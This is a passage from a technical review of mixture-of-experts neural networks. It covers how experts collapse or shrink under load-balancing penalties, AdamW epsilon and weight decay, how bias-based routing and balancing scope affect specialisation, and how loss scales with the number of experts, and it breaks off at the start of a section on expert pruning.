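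Which experts are worth having can depend on what the task demands. *Robust Experts* replaced parts of an image classifier with mixtures of up to 32 experts. It compared normal training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to mislead it. Each model used one of two balancing penalties. The gate still sent most images to very few experts under the "switch" penalty, but it kept several in use under the "entropy" penalty, especially in adversarial training.

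With normal training, no mixture clearly outperformed the original classifier without extra experts. In the switch-penalty models, at least one expert was as accurate by itself as the whole mixture. The ignored experts therefore seem to have been unneeded for ordinary classification, even though the feedback loop probably selected the experts that stayed in use by chance.

With adversarial training, the models trained with the entropy penalty were more accurate on manipulated images in nearly all configurations, which suggests collapse in the other models. Resistance to attack improved up to about eight experts and then declined, so the models with 16 and 32 experts had more than this training method could use.

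In three of the five model sizes, the collapsed models also contained experts that, when handling every image alone, withstood attacks better than the full mixture did. With four or 16 experts, the best of them classified roughly 25 percent of manipulated images correctly, and the best results were up to 7.5 percentage points above the original classifier. *Robust Experts* suggests that concentrated routing gave a few experts more thorough training. Another possible reason is that an attacker can manipulate an image so that the gate chooses a worse expert, and using one expert for every image removes that weakness. Either way, the gate was not making the best use of its experts.

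The effect of these penalties may not carry over to other networks. *Design and Behavior of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Layers in CNN-based Semantic Segmentation* (2026) used mixtures of eight experts to label street scenes. There, the switch penalty kept the most experts active and the entropy penalty caused the strongest collapse. The number of inactive experts thus depends on how the penalty interacts with the network, so it is a poor measure of how many experts the task needs.

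### Groups of neurons that compete

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a layer of 512 neurons into four, eight or 16 groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest response stays active. One term in the loss encourages a clear winner for every image, and another encourages equal use of the groups over a batch. They argue that without the second term, the same group could be active for every image, leaving only about $1/k$ of the layer's capacity in use, where $k$ is the number of groups. They do not report a run without that term, so their study does not test whether this collapse would occur.

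The network used all its groups almost equally, however many it had. On photographs from 100 classes, accuracy was 57.9 percent with four groups, 57.8 with eight and 56.8 with 16, compared with 58.8 for an undivided network. The layer has 512 neurons in every version, so adding groups makes each one smaller without adding capacity. The comparison therefore can't show whether the groups beyond four are surplus. A version with a separate trained gate and ordinary load balancing fell from 57.6 percent with four groups to 51.0 with 16, even though its use of the 16 was equivalent to using more than 14 equally.

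Another of their measurements suggests that experts that seldom come first may still be needed. They switched off groups one at a time in a comparison network that was trained to keep connections within groups, and in which all groups contribute to every answer. In one layer, one group had the strongest response for 86 of the 100 classes and another for only four. If the classes are equally common, their figures imply that switching off the first group lowers accuracy by about 19 percentage points and switching off the second lowers it by about 13.

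### Reading a silent expert

Deleting a truly silent expert from the finished model is safe. Its silence also implies that the model stopped using it during training, when it may have been redundant, badly placed or merely learning more slowly than its neighbours. Redundancy suggests building a smaller model next time, while bad placement suggests trying a different initialization or training method.

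Routing statistics can hint at whether ignored experts are unneeded if the task is simple enough. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) trained 98 configurations of small language models and combined expert use and specialisation into one score. On text from distinct domains of equal size, configurations with higher scores tended to have lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.80 (−1 would mean that the two rankings are exactly reversed). On ordinary web text, where the domains overlap and differ in size, the correlation was only −0.28. Expert use is therefore informative mainly when the designer already knows that the data divide into equal parts, and people who need to identify unneeded experts rarely know this. The usual checks for collapse also fail to detect duplicate experts (*Independent Modular Networks*, 2023).

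Two more training runs would be much more informative than examining the gate more closely. One would use the same number of experts with a method that keeps them in use, and the other would use only as many experts as the original model ended up using. If neither run changes the loss, the ignored experts were probably surplus. If keeping the experts in use lowers the loss, they were not surplus, even if the finished original model depended little on them. None of the studies described here reports both runs with several random starts and training losses, so none settles whether the experts that training ignores are generally the ones the task can do without.

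## What do weight decay and the optimiser do to weak experts?

An expert's parameters can shrink until its output no longer matters, even while the gate keeps sending it inputs. In large language models, whether this happens depends heavily on the optimiser, the rule that uses gradients to update the parameters.

### The two parts of an AdamW step

The four-vowel mixtures used plain gradient descent, but many large language models use AdamW. For each parameter $\theta$, it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. NVIDIA's *Epsilon ϵ in Adam optimizer* sets out the full procedure. Apart from a correction that matters only in the first steps, each update is

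$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\lambda\theta-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The decay term $\eta\lambda\theta$ pulls every parameter toward zero regardless of the data. The last term, the gradient step, lowers the loss.

Dividing by $\sqrt v$ cancels the scale of the gradients. If every gradient became a thousand times smaller, the gradient step would stay the same, as long as $\epsilon$ remained negligible. This weakens the feedback loop between gate weight and learning speed. Under AdamW, an expert with a steadily low gate weight can still learn at nearly full speed.

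If a parameter stops receiving gradients, its average $m$ soon fades and only weight decay still changes it. Each step then multiplies the parameter by $1-\eta\lambda$. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, the factor is 0.99997, which halves the parameter about every 23,000 steps. After 90,000 steps, about 7 percent of it remains. Real training runs usually lower the learning rate, and if it fell from 0.0003 to zero along a cosine curve over the same 90,000 steps, about 26 percent would remain.

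A parameter that does receive gradients settles where the two terms balance, which is at $\theta=u/\lambda$, where $u$ is the average of $-m/(\sqrt v+\epsilon)$. If the average gradient step becomes 100 times smaller, the value at which the parameter settles therefore becomes 100 times smaller too.

Implementations differ in what they do with an expert that receives no inputs in a given step. In the neural-network library PyTorch, a gradient stored as zero still triggers an update, while a missing gradient makes the optimiser skip the parameter. With a stored zero, decay keeps shrinking the expert, and as Ahrac and colleagues point out, leftover momentum (the average $m$) can move it too. Vaidya, Vinod and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertMuon-Compass*, left the weights and momentum of such experts unchanged. An expert that the gate has never picked will thus shrink towards zero in one system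 and keep its random starting values in another, which matters only if the gate later picks it.

### When epsilon is no longer negligible

A common default for $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$. If a parameter's gradient has a constant size $g$, its gradient step is $g/(g+\epsilon)$ of the full size:

| Gradient size | Step with $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ | Step with $\epsilon=10^{-12}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 99% | 100% |
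| $10^{-8}$ | 50% | 100% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 1% | 99% |
| $10^{-11}$ | 0.1% | 91% |

The decay term doesn't contain $\epsilon$, so it shrinks parameters toward zero at full strength in every row. With gradients of $10^{-10}$ and the default $\epsilon$, the part of the update that comes from the data is only 1 percent of its usual size.

Gradients this small do occur in large models. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) argues that because gradients shrink as a network gets wider, any constant $\epsilon$ becomes too large at some width. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), lowering $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss of a model with 4.8 billion parameters. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) found that the loss got much worse once $\epsilon$ came close to the typical gradient size, while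 lowering it well below that size made almost no difference. LongCat-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion parameters, was trained with $\epsilon = 10^{-16}$.

Sparse routing makes small gradients more likely. The training loss is an average over all the tokens in a batch, but an expert gets a gradient only from its own tokens. With 768 experts and eight active per token, an evenly used expert processes one token in 96. Compared with what it would be if the expert processed every token, its gradient ranges from about a tenth as large, if the tokens' gradients point in random directions, to about a hundredth as large, if they all point the same way. The gate weight shrinks the gradient further. In experiments that raised $\epsilon$ to imitate larger models, *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that a single constant $\epsilon$ also made the router learn less as the model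 grew.

### Earlier cases of units silenced by decay

Researchers had seen weight decay silence parts of a network well before this. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained small image classifiers made of filters, units that each detect one pattern across an image. After ordinary training, many filters did not respond to any image. The table shows the share of these silent filters and the test error, averaged over three runs. CIFAR-10 is a ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100.

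| Training method | Silent, CIFAR-10 | Test error | Silent, CIFAR-100 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, L2 of 0.0001 | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 37.4% |
| Adam, no decay | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Adam, weight decay of 0.0001 | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |
| Adam, L2 of 0.0001 | 70% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam, L2 of 0.001 | 83% | 13.1% | 76% | 39.0% |

L2 regularisation, an older way of shrinking weights, adds $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient before the optimiser computes its averages, whereas weight decay shrinks the parameter separately. The two are equivalent for plain gradient descent after adjusting $\lambda$, but Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that they are not equivalent for Adam, and proposed AdamW, which applies the decay separately. If the data supply no gradient, Adam with L2 divides $\lambda\theta$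 by roughly its own size, so each step has the full length $\eta$ however small the parameter is. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight of 0.02 would reach zero in about 70 steps, whereas AdamW with a decay of 0.1 would need 23,000 steps to halve it. *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks* (2018) analysed this effect mathematically and found that Adam with L2 removes weights faster than gradient descent with momentum.

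Mehta and colleagues think that weight decay removes filters that respond to few images. Such filters seldom get a gradient from the data, while the decay acts on them at every step. The same is true of a rarely used expert.

These results fit the 1991 claim well in one respect, because harder tasks left fewer silent filters. The share was 47 percent for 100 classes compared with 70 percent for ten, and 57 percent for objects on cluttered backgrounds compared with 70 percent on clean ones. Deleting the silent filters did not change the test error. But the number of silent filters can't measure what the task needs, because it also depends on the training settings. On CIFAR-10, gradient descent with a weaker L2 setting silenced no filters and reached the same 10.5 percent error as the best Adam run. When Mehta and colleagues made L2 ten times stronger for Adam on CIFAR-100, more filters fell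 silent and the training loss rose from 0.10 to 1.06.

*VideoEditor-MoE* (2026) reports a similar problem in a 56-billion-parameter video-editing mixture, which was built from a smaller trained network and trained further using Adam with L2 regularisation. The experts' weights shrank to a median of 1.6 percent of their original size, while comparable weights in blocks without experts kept 52 percent. The ratio of output to input in the main expert layers fell to 0.005 times that in neighbouring ordinary blocks, compared with 0.97 times in a run with AdamW. *VideoEditor-MoE* describes the comparison between the runs as diagnostic rather than a controlled experiment, because they had different histories. In the project's 14-billion-parameter model, the experts started with ten times the learning rate of the rest of the network. If the larger model's experts did too, this would account for part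 of the difference between experts and ordinary blocks.

### Shrinking experts under AdamW

Experts can still shrink after a switch to AdamW, as Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in language models with 768 routed experts per layer, eight of them active for each token. Most of their experiments used a model with about 60 billion parameters, of which one billion are active at a time. Its first layer is ordinary, and each of the other 31 has 768 routed experts plus one shared expert. They made the model sparser, narrower and deeper than usual to make failures easier to see. They trained it for 90,000 steps on about 280 billion tokens, with a weight decay of 0.1. An adjustable bias on each expert's score kept expert use roughly even.

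In a long training run, the routed experts' weights in the early layers grew at first, then shrank to less than a tenth of their starting size. The first layer with experts was affected most, and the later layers much less. The shared experts' weights stayed a normal size. The 60-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with expert weights in the early layers ending at about a tenth of the size of those in later layers.

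These experts had plenty of inputs. Each training step covered about 3.1 million tokens, which is about 33,000 per expert if all are used evenly. Training and validation loss fell normally, and the usual measures of balance showed no problem. Yet when Jin and colleagues switched off all 768 routed experts in an affected layer, the model's quality hardly changed. Because they removed all of them at once, no other routed expert in that layer could have been covering for a missing one.

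The design of the experts helps explain how a tenfold drop in weights could have such a large effect. Each expert has three weight matrices. It multiplies the outputs of two of them together and passes the result through the third. If all three shrink to a tenth of their size, the expert's output shrinks to roughly a thousandth. The gradient for each matrix depends on the sizes of the other two, so it falls to about a hundredth, and $\epsilon$ then suppresses it even more.

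Jin and colleagues found that the typical gradient size in the lower experts, measured by $\sqrt v$, could fall far below $10^{-8}$. The gradient steps then became very small while weight decay continued. For decay alone to shrink a weight to a tenth of its size over 90,000 steps, the learning rate would have to average about 0.00026.

A normal loss curve can also hide the opposite problem. In the language model described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the outputs of some experts in the deeper layers became extremely large, but the training loss hardly changed. The model's developers now track the ratio of the largest to the median size of expert activations.

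### Restoring the weights

Lowering AdamW's $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$ largely prevented the experts from shrinking, and switching to the Muon optimiser did too. Muon rescales the averaged gradient of a whole weight matrix so that the update is nearly the same size however small the gradients are. Muon also has an $\epsilon$, but adds it to the overall size of the gradient matrix, which is much larger than a typical entry. Jin and colleagues estimate that Muon's usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-7}$ affects their experts about as much as an AdamW $\epsilon$ of $10^{-11}$ would.

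However, the models with restored weights did not do correspondingly better on downstream tests. Large weights are therefore poor evidence that an expert is useful. One possible reason is that an optimiser that cancels the scale of gradients takes full-sized steps even when the gradients are mostly noise. Such steps can keep the weights large without improving the expert.

In a companion study, Li, Jin and colleagues describe experts of this sort in the early layers of models with about 50 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer. The gate spread the tokens evenly, but many experts responded to similar tokens and added little to the output. For a typical token, the gate gave almost equal scores to the first and eighth of the experts it chose. The experts' parameters still differed, so comparing parameters alone would miss this redundancy. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to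 random starting values and noisy early updates.

Muon does not prevent experts from collapsing if its effective weight decay is too strong. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes preliminary runs in which the effective decay rates for matrices trained with Muon and parameters trained with AdamW differed by about a factor of ten. After about 450 billion tokens, experts began to collapse, and the failure spread through the first three layers with experts until training broke down. Decay is multiplied by the learning rate, so the same nominal decay setting can shrink weights by very different amounts. The developers fixed the mismatch by rescaling Muon's updates so that both optimisers could use similar learning rates.

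### An extra loss for the first 4,000 steps

Jin and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is that the upper layers make too little use of what the lower experts compute. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running representation, so the information already there still reaches the upper layers when a lower layer adds nothing useful. The upper layers can learn to predict the next token from that information alone. Improving the lower experts' outputs then reduces the loss very little, so those experts' gradients become tiny.

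To create this demand, the researchers attached a second prediction task to the first layer with experts. The model predicts the next token directly from that layer's representation, and the researchers add the error to the training loss. Upper layers can't reduce this error because the prediction bypasses them. The method is called LM Loss as Auxiliary Loss (LLAL).

In a model with 180 billion parameters, Jin and colleagues used the extra loss for only 4,000 of 135,000 training steps, about 3 percent. The experts did not collapse, even after the extra loss was removed. Validation loss and load balance both improved. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, rose by 2.8 points, and the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, rose by 4.8. Their explanation for the lasting effect is that the upper layers had learned to use the lower experts' outputs, so the ordinary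 loss continued to train those experts.

### Why the first few thousand steps matter

The timing of the extra loss reflects their finding that the first few thousand steps can determine which layers end up with healthy experts, and that later recovery is difficult. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) also cites earlier work in which routing settled early in training. In the language model described in *Motif 3* (2026), the earliest layers with experts were the most prone to using them unevenly. Its developers added random noise to the routing and gradually reduced it, so that more experts received tokens before early choices could reinforce themselves. With this change, the training loss fell faster during the initial phase.

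Neural networks without experts can also have such critical periods. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille and Rovere, 2017) found that a temporary defect in the training images could permanently impair a network, depending on when the defect began and how long it lasted. Turning the images upside down did no lasting harm. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reproduced much of this behaviour in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, and linked it to the network's depth and to competition between sources of information. The competition between lower experts and upper layers may work similarly, although the study does not cover experts.

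Poor early training data may do less permanent damage than the term "critical learning period" suggests. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier on heavily pixelated pictures and then on clean ones for 160 epochs. It ended up less accurate than a classifier trained only on clean pictures. But the learning rate fell by 3 percent per epoch, so after 100 epochs of pixelated pictures it was about 5 percent of its starting value. When Pawlak reset the learning rate at the switch to clean pictures, most of the difference in accuracy disappeared.

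Collapsed experts might partly recover in the same way, since the learning rate in Jin and colleagues' runs also fell over time. But a higher learning rate would speed up decay as much as the gradient steps, so it would not change the balance between them. It would also not make the upper layers depend on the lower experts. Experts can also collapse after the early period. The collapse in the Laguna runs began after 450 billion tokens, more than the 60-billion-parameter model was trained on in total.

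### Removable, but possibly useful

The hundreds of shrunken experts in each affected layer could be removed almost entirely from the finished models, but the result with the extra loss suggests that they were not unneeded during training. A model of the same design reached a lower validation loss when its lower experts stayed in use, which is the usual sign of collapse.

The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The extra loss trains everything up to the first layer with experts, including that layer's shared expert and the attention parts, so some or all of the improvement could come from those parts rather than the routed experts. A better test would apply the extra loss to two models, one with all its routed experts and one with only shared experts in the lower layers. If the second did equally well, the original model did not need the routed experts it silenced in those layers.

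Jin and colleagues found collapsed layers in three released models, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max, as well as in experimental models built to expose the problem.

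## Why do large models keep all their experts in use?

An adjustable bias kept sending tokens even to the collapsed experts that Jin and colleagues found. Most large language models have a similar mechanism, so an unneeded expert can't simply lose its inputs, as the spare experts did in the vowel mixtures. But every expert may also have useful work to do, since predicting text from the whole web is a far larger task than telling four vowels apart, and either explanation would account for equal use.

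### A penalty on ignoring experts

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give the standard load-balancing penalty. For a batch of tokens, let $f_i$ be the fraction of the gate's selections that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ the average probability that the gate assigns to it. With $N$ experts, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{balance}}=N\sum_i f_iP_i.$$

If the two fractions agree, so that $f_i=P_i=p_i$, the penalty is the number of experts divided by the effective number:

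$$N\sum_i p_i^2=\frac{N}{n_{\text{eff}}}.$$

With 64 experts, the load-balancing penalty is 8 if the model uses eight of them evenly and 1 if it uses all 64 evenly. Training multiplies this penalty by a small constant $\alpha$ and adds it to the prediction loss. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (Omi, Sen and Farhadi, 2025) uses $\alpha=0.01$. At that value, dropping 56 of the 64 experts would add 0.07 to the loss, the same increase as from a 7 percent rise in perplexity. If a well-trained model doesn't need those 56 experts, dropping them won't improve its predictions, so nothing offsets the larger penalty.

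The penalty works through the same gradient as the 1991 error functions. The counts $f_i$ don't change smoothly, so training treats them as constants and adjusts only the probabilities. For a single token with gate weights $g_i$, the penalty is then $\sum_i g_i\,(Nf_i)$. This is the second error function of Jacobs and colleagues with $Nf_i$ in place of the expert's squared error, and the gradient on a gate score is

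$$\alpha\,g_i\Big(Nf_i-\sum_j g_jNf_j\Big).$$

The quantity $Nf_i$ is the expert's load divided by an equal share, so it is 0 for an unused expert, 1 for an expert with an equal share and 2 for one with twice that. Load balancing therefore acts as if an expert's error increased with its load.

When two experts are equally good, the 1991 gradient doesn't change how inputs are split between them, but even a very weak penalty pushes the split toward half and half. A worse expert can still lose all its inputs if its disadvantage is large enough. In a dense mixture that scores each expert separately, that means a disadvantage above roughly $\alpha$ when the other experts have about equal shares. So the penalty most reliably protects redundant experts, the ones self-pruning would have to remove. In the linear-expert experiments of Candocia and colleagues, it also drove the effective number of experts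 toward the total, leaving none to prune. A related penalty kept all 15 experts in use in the digit classifier of Krishnamurthy and colleagues.

### Busy chips and starved experts

Engineers accept this drawback for two reasons. The first is speed. A large model's experts don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a few, and each token goes to the chips that hold its experts. The layer can't finish before its busiest chip does. If one of eight chips receives a quarter of the tokens, twice its equal share, the experts' computation takes about twice as long as it would with perfect balance.

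The second reason is the feedback loop between gate and experts, which can leave useful experts undertrained. When Omi and colleagues trained language models without any balancing, the gate used only some of the 32 experts on 77 million tokens of validation text, whereas models trained with balancing used all of them. The researchers stopped the unbalanced runs early, so it's unclear whether the unused experts would have lowered the final loss.

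*MoE Routing Testbed* argues that keeping every expert in use requires much less balance than running the hardware efficiently. An expert stays in use if it gets a meaningful training signal over the whole run. Hardware efficiency requires near-perfect balance in every micro-batch, the small group of sequences that a chip processes at one time. Designers who treated the two as one problem chose much stricter balancing than the experts needed.

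Some evidence from the testbed supports this. When the researchers divided the layer into more and smaller experts, the models with the lowest loss used their experts less evenly. They also tested the common shortcut of capping how many tokens an expert may accept and letting the rest skip the layer. With tight caps, strong balancing over very few sequences gave the lowest loss, apparently because fewer tokens were skipped, but the experts specialised less. Without caps, the experts in the best models were both evenly used and specialised. Strict balancing can therefore look necessary for learning when it is compensating for a cap that engineers added for speed. The argument still lacks a direct measurement of how little balance is enough to keep every expert in use.

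### Steering the selection with a bias

A penalty can pull the gate away from the choices that predict text best. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) avoids this by adding no penalty to the loss. Instead, it adds a bias to each expert's score when the gate selects the top $k$. After every training step, the bias of an underused expert goes up by a small amount, often 0.001, and the bias of an overused one goes down. So a surplus expert's bias keeps rising until the expert gets tokens.

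Quantile balancing is a newer version that calculates the bias directly from the scores instead of adjusting it in small steps (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*). Suppose every expert should receive one token in four, and on four tokens an expert falls short of selection by 5, 4, 3 and 1 points. A bias just above 1 would have given it exactly one token, so the method uses about that value in the next training step. Kimi K3 uses a form of this method. It activates 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so each expert's quota is about 1.8 percent of the tokens.

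Jin and colleagues found that in some layers of the released Kimi K3 model, the bias overrides the gate's first choice for more than 70 percent of tokens and occasionally promotes experts that the gate's scores rank below 400th. In those layers, the bias influences which experts run at least as much as the gate does.

That doesn't necessarily make the promoted experts bad choices. The gate learned its scores while the bias was active, so training never required the scores to rank experts well on their own. An expert with a large, steady bias may score low on every token and still be the right choice for the tokens where its own score is highest. Comparing the model's loss with and without the bias would partly test this, but a fair test would also give the gate time to adapt to the bias's removal.

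With a bias, the gate can also ignore an expert by selecting it but giving it little weight. This can happen because the bias affects only the selection, while the selected experts' weights come from their unbiased scores. Token counts don't show this, so Li, Jin and colleagues apply the usual measure of imbalance to the experts' total weights instead. They report that in the later layers of their models, a minority of experts tends to receive a disproportionate share of the weight.

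### Balancing over a few sequences or over many

If a micro-batch contains only computer code, a penalty calculated on that micro-batch pushes the gate to spread the code over all the experts, including any that would do better specializing in law or poetry. A penalty calculated over the whole training batch allows an expert to receive no code, as long as it gets enough tokens from other texts.

Qiu and colleagues compared the two in a language model with 3.4 billion parameters and 64 routed experts per layer, four of them active per token. They trained it on 120 billion tokens and measured average perplexity on held-out text from several domains.

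| Balancing method | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 4 | 8.167 |
| Penalty | 32 | 8.062 |
| Penalty | 512 | 8.038 |
| Bias | 4 | 8.521 |
| Bias | 512 | 8.080 |

Both methods did better when they balanced expert use over more sequences, and with 512 sequences they were almost equal. The penalty also did better with more sequences in models with 15 billion and 43 billion parameters. In the 15-billion-parameter model, balancing over 512 sequences instead of 16 lowered perplexity from 5.778 to 5.603.

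The gain depends on the variety of the text and hardly on the number of tokens. A larger group of tokens also gives a less noisy estimate of each expert's share, so the researchers tested whether this explained the gain. They drew random tokens from the whole batch, but only as many as a micro-batch contains. Perplexity was 8.041, practically the same as with the full batch. Balancing over more varied text also made the experts more specialised. With global balancing, some experts clearly favoured one domain, while with small-scope balancing the gate used nearly the same experts for code, mathematics and literature.

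*MoE Routing Testbed* reached the same conclusion with four balancing methods, including one that gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens. All four worked well at a large enough scope. Its larger test used models with 9.6 billion parameters, trained on two trillion tokens. Whether the penalty covered 4, 16 or 64 sequences, about 4 percent of selections would have had to move to make use perfectly even. The loss was still lower with the larger scopes, so how evenly the models used their experts can't explain the difference.

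Balancing expert use over a whole batch can still leave it uneven within each micro-batch, so some engineers add a second mechanism. In a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 256 experts, Neitemeier and colleagues calculated the quantile biases exactly over the whole batch. In the least balanced layer, the busiest expert received on average 1.7 times an equal share over a training step, but 6.4 times an equal share within a micro-batch. A separate correction to the gate's gradients reduced the micro-batch figure to about 4.5. After 100 billion tokens, the corrected model predicted benchmark text slightly worse than the uncorrected one, but in a separate comparison at 500 billion tokens, its average accuracy was higher, at 48.6 percent versus 48.3. Each version was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

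### Does balancing make experts alike?

If balancing keeps redundant experts supplied with tokens, a model could end up with many near-copies. Omi and colleagues argue that the standard penalty encourages this. When the gate is close to indifferent between experts, a small change in a token's representation sends it to a different expert, so many experts see similar tokens and learn the same things. To measure this, they run all the experts on the same tokens and average the cosine of the angle between their outputs over all pairs:

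$$\text{similarity}=\operatorname*{average}_{x}\;\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(E_i(x),E_j(x)\big).$$

Identical experts would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

Their alternative penalty, which does not depend on token counts, pushes the gate's weight vectors for different experts toward right angles, so that similar tokens get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts. The table gives the lowest similarity of any layer.

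| Model | Balancing method | Perplexity | Lowest similarity in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 627 million parameters | Standard penalty | 14.09 | 0.0255 |
| 627 million parameters | Alternative penalty | 13.69 | 0.0044 |
| 3.14 billion parameters | Standard penalty | 8.52 | 0.0241 |
| 3.14 billion parameters | Alternative penalty | 8.30 | 0.0028 |

The standard penalty produced similarity roughly six to nine times as high, and most of it appeared early in training, when the token representations were changing fastest. But 0.024 is still very close to zero, so the typical pair of experts in the layers the table describes is far from identical. A few pairs could still be duplicates. Thirty-two experts form 496 pairs, and if 12 of those were exact copies and the rest were unrelated, the average would also be about 0.024. The measure also includes experts' outputs on tokens the gate would never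 send them, and those outputs have no effect on the model.

More importantly, both kinds of model in the table use balancing. Omi and colleagues give no similarity figure for their unbalanced runs, so their results show that one way of balancing makes experts more alike than another does, but not that balancing makes them more alike than no balancing would. Models trained with the alternative penalty also kept all their experts in use, and even within a single sequence they used at least 99 percent of them on average. Their experts were less similar and their perplexity was lower, which suggests that a model can be balanced without much redundancy.

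In *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to get both by adding two losses to the standard penalty, which they note controls how much each expert is used but not what it learns. The first loss grows when two experts active on the same token respond to it in similar ways. The second encourages tokens to follow consistent routes from one layer to the next. Together, the two losses lowered perplexity by up to 2.7 percent. In one set of tests, models trained with them and using six active experts did better than models trained without them and using ten.

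Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, examine a stricter form of balancing that makes every token use the same number of experts from each chip. Experts on different chips then train on much the same mix of tokens, so the researchers expect them to learn redundant functions. Their own method balances the load between groups of experts and encourages the gate to make clear choices within each group. After training on 58 billion tokens, their seven-billion-parameter model had 5.6 percent lower perplexity than OLMoE, a model of the same size, and its load was spread 40 percent more evenly across experts.

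How much balance conflicts with specialisation therefore depends heavily on the method. This weakens the case against balancing, but the surplus experts remain. Training that makes experts differ can give a duplicate its own function, but the task may not need that function.

### More experts, lower loss

In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models benefit from extra experts. They trained over 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion parameters, varying the number of experts per layer from 2 to 1,024 and, separately, the size of each expert. Within each comparison, they kept the number of expert parameters active per token the same, so extra experts added capacity but almost no computation.

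For experts of a given size, the loss kept falling as the number of experts grew, up to the largest ratio tested, where the layer had 128 times as many expert parameters as were active for each token. Five repeated runs with different random starts had almost identical losses, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Dividing an ordinary layer into small parts that all stay active made the loss worse, with or without a learned gate to weight them, so the benefit comes from the added parameters and not from splitting the layer.

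Models trained with fewer experts did worse, so the added experts were needed as a group, though not necessarily every one of them. If a model with 1,024 experts beats one with 512, some of the additional 512 must have been useful, but a model with 800 might have done just as well.

The amount of training data also matters, since experts that are surplus in a short training run can be useful in a longer one. With only 10 or 20 million active parameters, the mixtures never beat an ordinary network with the same number of active parameters. Each model had trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter, so the smallest ones had seen little text. When the researchers gave the 10-million models 20 times as much data and the 20-million models five times as much, the results came to resemble those of the 50-million models, where mixtures often beat the ordinary network.

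*Slicing and Dicing* also comes close to testing for collapse. Of the balancing settings it compared, the one with a weak penalty and no bias had the highest loss at every model size and used the experts least evenly. Stronger balancing brought more experts into use and lowered the loss, which suggests that at least some of the neglected experts were worth using. The other settings mostly gave similar results, but with 512 or more experts, a bias that moved in steps of 0.001 raised the loss, perhaps because the steps were too coarse for so many experts. A designer who kept that setting while adding experts could easily conclude that the model had too many experts when the problem was the balancing.

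### Where the returns flatten

*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) cites work from 2022 in which the gains from adding experts shrank considerably beyond 256 experts. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) describes how researchers in 2024 challenged the idea that mixtures bring diminishing returns as models grow. They attributed the pattern partly to the experimental design, because the earlier models had all trained on the same number of tokens and used experts of a fixed size. With smaller experts and longer training, mixtures did better than ordinary networks at any amount of computation.

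More recent scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and training data, support the same conclusion. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted one that includes sparsity, a measure of how much of the model is inactive for each token. Greater sparsity lowered the best achievable loss at all five computing budgets it examined. The best models also had more total parameters and fewer active ones. However, these budgets cover only the model's arithmetic. Every extra expert also takes up memory, so a designer may have to stop adding experts long before the loss stops improving.

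The published results give no fixed number at which experts become surplus for predicting broad text, but extra experts help some skills more than others. *Parameters vs FLOPs* cites experiments in which more experts kept improving performance on memorisation tasks, while reasoning performance levelled off and fell behind that of ordinary networks with the same total number of parameters. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that greater sparsity did not consistently improve or worsen reasoning performance. An expert that contributes nothing to a reasoning test may still store facts that help the model predict text. A designer who cares only about reasoning could therefore regard many experts as surplus, even though removing them would raise the training loss.

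## How much can be removed from a trained model?

Adding experts usually lowers a language model's loss, yet engineers can often delete many of them after training. This practice, called expert pruning, saves memory. If half the experts can be removed with little harm to performance, the trained model was still using experts it did not need, which is the opposite of self-pruning.

### Deleting the experts that contribute least

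Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, pruned models with 21 billion to one trillion parameters, without the fine-tuning that often follows pruning. They first ran each model on calibration data, a sample of text for measuring what the experts do, and gave every expert a score:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{|X_i|}\sum_{x\in X_i} g_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|.$$

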